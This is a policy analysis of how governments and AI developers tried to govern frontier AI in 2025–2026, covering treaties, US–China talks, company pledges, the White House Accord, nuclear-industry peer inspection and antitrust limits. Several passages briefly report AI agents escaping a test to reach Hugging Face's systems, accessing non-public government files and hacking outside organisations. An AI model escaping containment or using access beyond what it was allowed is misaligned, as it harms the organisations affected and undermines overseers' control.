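China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to create it on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes safe and fair AI. Most of the founders are in Asia or Africa, and the others include Russia, Serbia and Brazil (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam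 signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The total has since reached 38, but the United States has not joined.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian government followed on 18 November. The Russian business site Klerk (2026) reports that the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two.

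WAICO has only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, the Council can also admit observers and create working groups. The main functions listed in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) are to harmonise technical standards, make AI products work together and support open-source software. None of these would require a member to stop a training run or admit an inspector. BRICS Africa Channel reports that WAICO's principles include respect for each country's sovereignty and help for poorer countries that want to develop AI.

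WAICO is therefore closest to the "collaborative" that Ho and colleagues described, an institution that would help countries obtain AI they could not build alone. Its members have reason to stay because they hope to receive technology and training, and they have little reason to cheat. China gives up little by joining, and it gains a headquarters in Shanghai and an early say in standards.

Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, suggests that the organisation might adopt legally binding principles and guidelines without negotiating another treaty, and that the United Nations would then find the organisation hard to ignore. China is the only founder with developers close to the frontier, so rules that restricted those developers would show much more about the organisation than its present work can.

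### A human rights treaty and a European law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The European Union, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* calls it legally binding, but it binds only those that ratify it. It cannot enter into force until five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and a year after the signing it was still not in force.

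The treaty's members would have to ensure that AI does not undermine human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They could largely choose how to do this, through legislation or other measures, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. The duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government decides whether to apply the same duties or deal with the risks in another way.

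Article 3, the most important for frontier AI, excludes national defence from the convention and lets members exempt work that protects national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with the rights the convention protects. A government could therefore race to build a superintelligence in a military laboratory without breaching the convention. Members must report to one another on what they have done, and they settle disputes by negotiation. Any member can leave on about three months' notice.

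The European Union's AI Act is much stronger. It presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries a "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more. So 27 states have given a joint authority real power over frontier AI. But they already shared a court, a market and decades of law, and most of the companies they regulate are foreign. A developer can also escape the Act by keeping its models out of the EU.

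### The United Nations and the national institutes

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that must not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss the report and their own experience. Both cover only civilian uses. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

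The panel can still change what governments believe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. If such warnings raise governments' estimates of the danger, they could help more than a weak rule would. The General Assembly has called an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December to build support for the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027.

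The work of the network of national AI safety institutes is more technical. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, after several institutes had jointly tested a Meta model to see whether their results matched. An inspectorate would need this kind of work, because governments cannot enforce a limit on dangerous abilities if their experts measure those abilities differently. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, and they now describe its subject as measurement, evaluation and science. China has never been a member, so American and Chinese experts cannot yet use the network to build trust in each other's tests.

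### What Washington and Beijing announced in September

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House fact sheet, quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. China's statement called the talks the China–U.S. AI Dialogue.

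The difference in names matters little, since both governments confirmed the talks and the channel. These are political commitments. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Under tit for tat, a false alarm can set off a long series of retaliations, which a quick explanation through a channel might stop. But Berkowitz notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Each side can therefore keep the promise while saying very little. An AI system that escaped from an American laboratory, for example, might not count as an incident, and reporting it would embarrass the government and the developer. The United States and the Soviet Union were more exact in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained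 incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

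In China's account, published by the state newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. This is broader than Bessent's account because it also covers civilian AI, but weaker because Xi was urging both countries to act, whereas Bessent described a promise they had already made. Global Times reported no promise about military decisions. The White House had not published its own account by 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, so the American version then came only from an interview.

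Bessent also described the promise inconsistently. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target might break the first rule but not the second.

The governments had been clearer in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides published that sentence in their accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it afterwards. If the American and Chinese presidents did agree on something wider in Shenzhen, a joint text would have taken little effort and would have prevented this uncertainty.

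Even a clear promise would be very hard to verify. An officer might approve a machine's choice within seconds, and no foreign inspector would be in the room to see whether the officer had considered it. Both militaries also have their own reasons to keep commanders in charge, so compliance would be weak evidence that the promise had changed anything. The promise would not slow frontier AI development, because it concerns how armed forces use AI, not how powerful a system companies may build.

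Trump told the other leaders at Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he also told Fox News, CNA reports, that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules and would work on them together. These statements are compatible if he would accept national rules, or a bargain with China, but not an international body with power over American companies. That position would rule out most designs for a joint authority while he is president, but not a self-enforcing agreement between the two countries.

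### Chips and rare earths

Three days before the meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The new rule requires a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry objected and threatened countermeasures.

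The threat was believable because China had carried out a similar one. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China answered the next month with broad controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. Both governments then suspended their measures under a truce that now runs until 10 January 2027, though no court or council ordered them to. Each side could hurt the other quickly and visibly, and each gained by stopping, which is close to how Hume and Guzman expect promises to work.

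Chips would be harder to use in the same way to support a limit on AI. Outcasting works if an offender can regain what it lost by following the rules again. The United States restricts chips mainly to preserve its technological lead, and it has not offered to lift the restrictions if China accepts limits on training. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If the Chinese government expects to be denied the best chips whatever it does, it has no reason to accept limits in order to get them.

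The offer may also be losing value. The best chip China can buy with a licence is the H200, which Nvidia no longer counts among its leading products. Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few of them because they are trying to build their own chips, though he thinks they are many years behind. If he is right, access to better chips could remain a strong incentive for some time, but only if an American government were willing to allow their sale. Trump has suggested allowing sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

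Domestic politics makes any such bargain less certain. Trump's opponents won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and members have proposed a law to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Guo Shan, a research economist, told CNA that talks on AI safety have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

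### Calls for a body that could check

Countries without leading developers have been more willing to propose a joint authority. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement at the United Nations, and the Dutch government published it the next day. The European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it. The signatories included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

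The signatories want developers to test models before release and to give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider creating a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. The body could not impose penalties or stop a project, so its members would have to decide what to do after it alerted them.

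The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement when his country chairs the G20, so Britain's absence need not mean he rejects the idea. The absence of the United States and China matters much more, because nearly all frontier developers are based there.

Some signatories have already been affected by other countries' AI. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics site. A later review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. Australia cannot regulate what happens in an American laboratory, but it could make testing a condition of selling AI to Australians. The 21 countries could set that condition jointly without waiting for a new body, much as LaForge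 and Orr recommend, but the statement the countries signed commits none of them to do so.

Five days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He would begin with comparable tests and reports of incidents across borders, and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. It is still unsettled whether one country would accept another's evaluations and whether an international body could enforce anything itself.

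On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower request for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious security incidents. They also want developers to disconnect such models from outside networks at first. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they consider voluntary promises insufficient. Six companies had signed the White House Accord a month earlier.

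Containment may be a good place for a joint authority to begin. A developer loses relatively little by keeping a dangerous model off the internet during tests, and an escape can harm its own country first, so rivals could agree on the same precautions and still compete. But a few days before the letter, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI, although the president of her own Commission had signed the call for a possible new body. Officials who think their existing law is sufficient are unlikely to work hard to create another institution.

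### How the record fits the four views

The leading states have promised to talk, share information and keep humans in charge of weapons, most of which they would probably do anyway. The agreements include no penalties for breaking them, and Downs and colleagues would expect agreements this shallow not to need any.

The rules that do restrict developers come from authorities that can enforce them. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone reported a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The order restricted use, not training, and the evidence for it is open to dispute, but the company obeyed. No international body could have imposed such an order on an American developer. This fits Hobbes's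 view that promises do not bind without an enforcer, though the AI Act shows that states can also create an enforcer by agreement when they trust one another enough.

Governments have begun with scientific panels, common tests and regular meetings on AI, much as they did before the limits on CFCs, and Singapore has proposed the same kind of framework treaty. Chayes and Chayes can cite this sequence in support of their view. But the countries forming habits of cooperation on AI are mostly those with little to give up. The United States, which pressed for limits in the ozone talks, now opposes global rules on AI and voted against the scientific panel.

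Sceptics can claim that the two leading states have refused every serious limit on frontier AI. They also predict that states would break an agreement, but this has not been tested because there is no limit to break. The two states may have refused simply because neither government yet believes the danger is large enough to justify stopping. In that case, better evidence of danger could change their position. If they refused because they feared undetectable cheating, that fear would remain until inspectors had better tools.

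## Whether developers can bind one another

Developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, mostly to governments rather than to one another. If a company breaks such a promise, its rivals have no legal claim against it. Developers could instead sign contracts with each other and agree on damages for a breach. But courts do not enforce contracts that violate competition law, and a contract to slow down together might well violate it.

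### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to have their systems tested before release, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to tell the public what their systems could and could not do. Fortune (2023) reported that the commitments did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action".

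Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), graded 16 companies on each of the eight commitments, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with a low score may have broken its promise, or it may have kept the promise but disclosed little, as companies have some reason to do with security. Rivals see the same public record and cannot tell which happened, so the promises gave them little reassurance.

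At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, each promised to publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not stay below those thresholds. This is a promise to pause, though each company chooses its own thresholds.

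Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), graded them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent, and a framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52 per cent. Hardly any company had specified the level of capability at which it would stop development. The grades are for the documents and do not show how the companies behaved. But if a company has not said when it would stop, nobody can show that it failed to stop when it should have.

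Even a clear lapse has had few consequences. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety information about it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its promises, and no one had the authority to decide who was right.

### A pledge to pause, and why Anthropic dropped it

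Anthropic had made the clearest promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The pledge applied whatever other developers did, so Anthropic accepted that it might have to pause alone, which gives the developer that does so the lowest payoff in the table for A and B.

A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. It noted that governments had been slow to act. Under the new policy it would delay development only if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It promised regular reports on the risks of its models, and listed the measures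 it would take alone separately from those it thought the whole industry should take.

This is how a party reasons in an assurance game. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. Hobbes would not have accepted a fear that existed when a promise was made as an excuse for breaking it, so Anthropic would have to rely on what had changed since, such as faster competition and the lack of regulation. Anthropic withdrew the pledge after about two and a half years, but it did so openly, so everyone at least knew that the pledge no longer held.

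A promise to pause only when well ahead is much weaker than it may seem. Even if every developer made it, it could bind no more than one of them at a time, and that developer could resume as soon as the others caught up. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automated development of AI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes their admission of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories know from the inside how their companies make decisions, so their doubt that any one company would slow down alone deserves some weight.

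That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations, and each decided on its own to pause training on new models briefly. According to the Center for American Progress, they largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Each company was responding to harm that its own models had done and that it might have to pay for, so these pauses are weak evidence that a company would stop because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

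On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, they would coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and governments would seek worldwide cooperation. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it.

A company can accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not, because the evaluators do not slow it down. They could also make a later slowdown easier to trust, since a rival would sooner believe an outsider working inside the company than the company's own statements. Their value depends on terms that the company can set for itself, such as what they may see, whom they may tell and whether it can remove them. By contrast, the inspectors at American nuclear plants work for a government regulator, and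 a plant's owner cannot remove them.

### The text of the White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The one-page text describes four layers of control. On 3 December, the companies and the government agreed on dates for these layers (CNA, 2026).

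| Layer | Its task | Date agreed on 3 December | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Watch what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 | What happens if managers overrule it |
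| External auditor | Make an independent assessment of the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what to test and whether to publish |
| Committee of the board | Receive the reports and see that someone fixes the problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What it must do about a serious danger |

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States. By law, the committee's security agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and no one can prove that a company has broken a belief. The Accord uses the word "will" only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

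That reading is a little too harsh. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints extracts in which the companies also declare that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. The December dates help more, because whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year is a yes-or-no question. But the auditor may be in place a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. Auditors also have to assess whether the controls work "as intended", so a company could pass with controls that were intended to do very little.

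The Accord contains no penalty. It names no agency to supervise the companies, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, and each company can choose and pay its own auditor. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). He added that the companies were at stake if something went wrong. But the text gives no company a right to inspect another or see its audit.

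Defenders present the Accord as a beginning. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as saying that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". The National Law Review sees a case for general duties of this kind, because detailed technical rules would soon be out of date. According to the Accord's text, it may in time make sense to turn the four layers into law. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on technology at Harvard, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger.

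Duball also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff warnings about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team that could take such warnings to independent directors might have made a difference. But a company under pressure to release a model could ignore directors' questions too, unless someone outside the company would find out. None of the four layers concerns the pace of development, so a company could comply fully with the Accord without slowing down.

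### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The American nuclear industry is the best-known example of companies policing each other. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Eighteen months earlier, operators at a plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar fault, but nobody had passed the lesson on. By the end of 1979, the companies that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

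Joseph Rees describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends a couple of weeks at each site, watching people work and looking for weaknesses. INPO grades the plant and keeps the grade from the public, but shows it to the chief executives of all the companies at their annual meeting, so a chief executive with a bad grade has to face colleagues who know about it. A bad grade also raises the company's insurance premiums, because the insurer that the operators jointly own takes the grades into account when setting them.

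The companies put up with this because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. American law also makes every operator contribute if an accident exhausts the damaged plant's own insurance. Each company therefore has money at stake in how carefully the others operate.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top two executives soon left. The letter probably had much more force because the regulator had already shut the plant.

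Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. The regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the drop was due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO shows that companies can make each other more careful, but it never asked its members to run fewer reactors or delay new ones, so its record is little evidence of whether companies could make each other slow down.

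The closest body in AI is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Forum's fund for independent safety research and its voluntary arrangement for sharing information, about which the members have published very little. Felstead's list of members does not include xAI or Nvidia, which both signed the Accord.

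| | Nuclear operators' institute | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a member | A team that includes staff of other members | Nobody | An auditor the company hires |
| Who learns the result | All the chief executives | – | The company's own board |
| What a bad result costs | Embarrassment and higher premiums | – | Nothing stated |
| Who can stop the work | A government regulator | Nobody | Nobody under the Accord |

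A stronger forum could copy some of INPO's methods. Anthropic and OpenAI took a small step in that direction in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Developers would be much less willing to let a rival's engineers inspect a training project, because they compete for the same customers with methods they keep secret. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions and lost no customers by sharing what they knew. The forum could use its own permanent staff as inspectors instead of rivals' engineers, and show the other companies only a grade.

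Insurance would be harder to copy. Duball reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and insurers struggle to price unpredictable risks. The companies would also have to decide who spoke for the industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO and separate from the oil industry's lobby. The industry instead put its new safety centre inside its main lobbying association. The Frontier Model Forum helps its members communicate jointly about policy, so it could have the same conflict of interest if it began to grade them.

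### How competition law limits a joint slowdown

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe how a joint slowdown might work. In their proposal, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the work that led to it and notifies the others, who pause similar work. They all study the danger and resume when they have met agreed safety conditions. In the weakest version, only public pressure makes a company pause. In stronger versions, the companies sign an agreement, share a single auditor, or have a legal duty to stop.

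The signed agreement is the version most likely to be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Making people safer may not count as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because, it argued, cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

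Sharing technical information is much safer. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the American competition authorities approved of companies exchanging details of cyberattacks. Developers could probably share model weaknesses or incident reports on the same terms. The legal risk rises when they discuss how much to spend on training, when to release a model, or how fast to progress, because companies normally compete on these things.

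On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of a subscription. Their main evidence is that the heads of the other companies publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, and object only to the "shortcut" of doing it together.

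The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement, and evidence that competitors said or did similar things is not enough. The companies' best defence is therefore that they promised each other nothing. But if developers made their promises firm enough for rivals to rely on, with dates, limits and inspectors, they would give the subscribers the evidence they now lack. Even the Accord's promise to meet regularly may carry some legal risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

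Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks. Both may be right, since companies can discuss dangers without permission but probably cannot agree to limit how fast they develop AI. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and the regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

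Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Aidan Gomez of the smaller developer Cohere similarly complains that a few companies with common interests would be writing the rules. They have a point, because an agreement to train fewer models would save the leaders a great deal of money, and a safety standard that only they could afford would keep newcomers out. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms left to compete may take more risk than the public would want.

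Most of the competition lawyers and economists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance from the authorities. One warns that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harmed competition. Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and incident reporting. It would not protect a joint slowdown, because it covers only what the authorities themselves intend to do. State governments could still sue, and so could private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses.

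The companies would need an act of Congress to exempt their agreements from antitrust law. The exemption would have to cover agreements on training and release as well as conversations, and block private and state lawsuits. To answer Ferguson's worry, Congress could require a government official to approve each agreement and attend the meetings, keep prices off the agenda, and set an end date. There is some precedent. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under its supervision. An American exemption would not bind the European Union, which has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition. All the leading developers want to do business there.

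Companies can avoid the antitrust problem by asking for a law. American courts protect the right of competitors to lobby together, and a company that slows down because a statute requires it has not made an agreement with anyone. Competition law therefore leaves developers fairly free to ask for an enforcer, but restricts their ability to bind one another without one.

### Turning a promise into a legal duty

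Some promises already have legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. These rules punish a company more for misleading people than for being dangerous, and it is hard to show that a vague promise misled anyone.

New York's RAISE Act goes further. The state finished amending it in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows a California law that has applied since the beginning of 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers still write their own promises, as they did after Seoul, but the attorney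 general can now take them to court for breaking those promises.

These laws would not have saved Anthropic's pledge. California's law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore withdraw a promise it finds too expensive, but it may not break the promise while claiming to keep it. The fines are also small. A $3 million fine equals about 80 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, so the publicity of a court case would probably hurt it more than the penalty.

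Congress could set minimum standards that companies cannot withdraw. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a federal framework, built from recent and pending state laws, that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would require risk management and independent evaluations much like those in the Accord. Trump opposes new federal rules, and the Speaker of the House has called agreement on them "elusive".

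A statute of this kind gives each developer a legal duty to the government, but it also changes what developers can expect from each other. If Anthropic knew that a court would make OpenAI and Google pause at the same threshold, its stated reason for dropping the pledge would be much weaker. Anthropic would still have to worry about developers in China, whom an American statute cannot reach.
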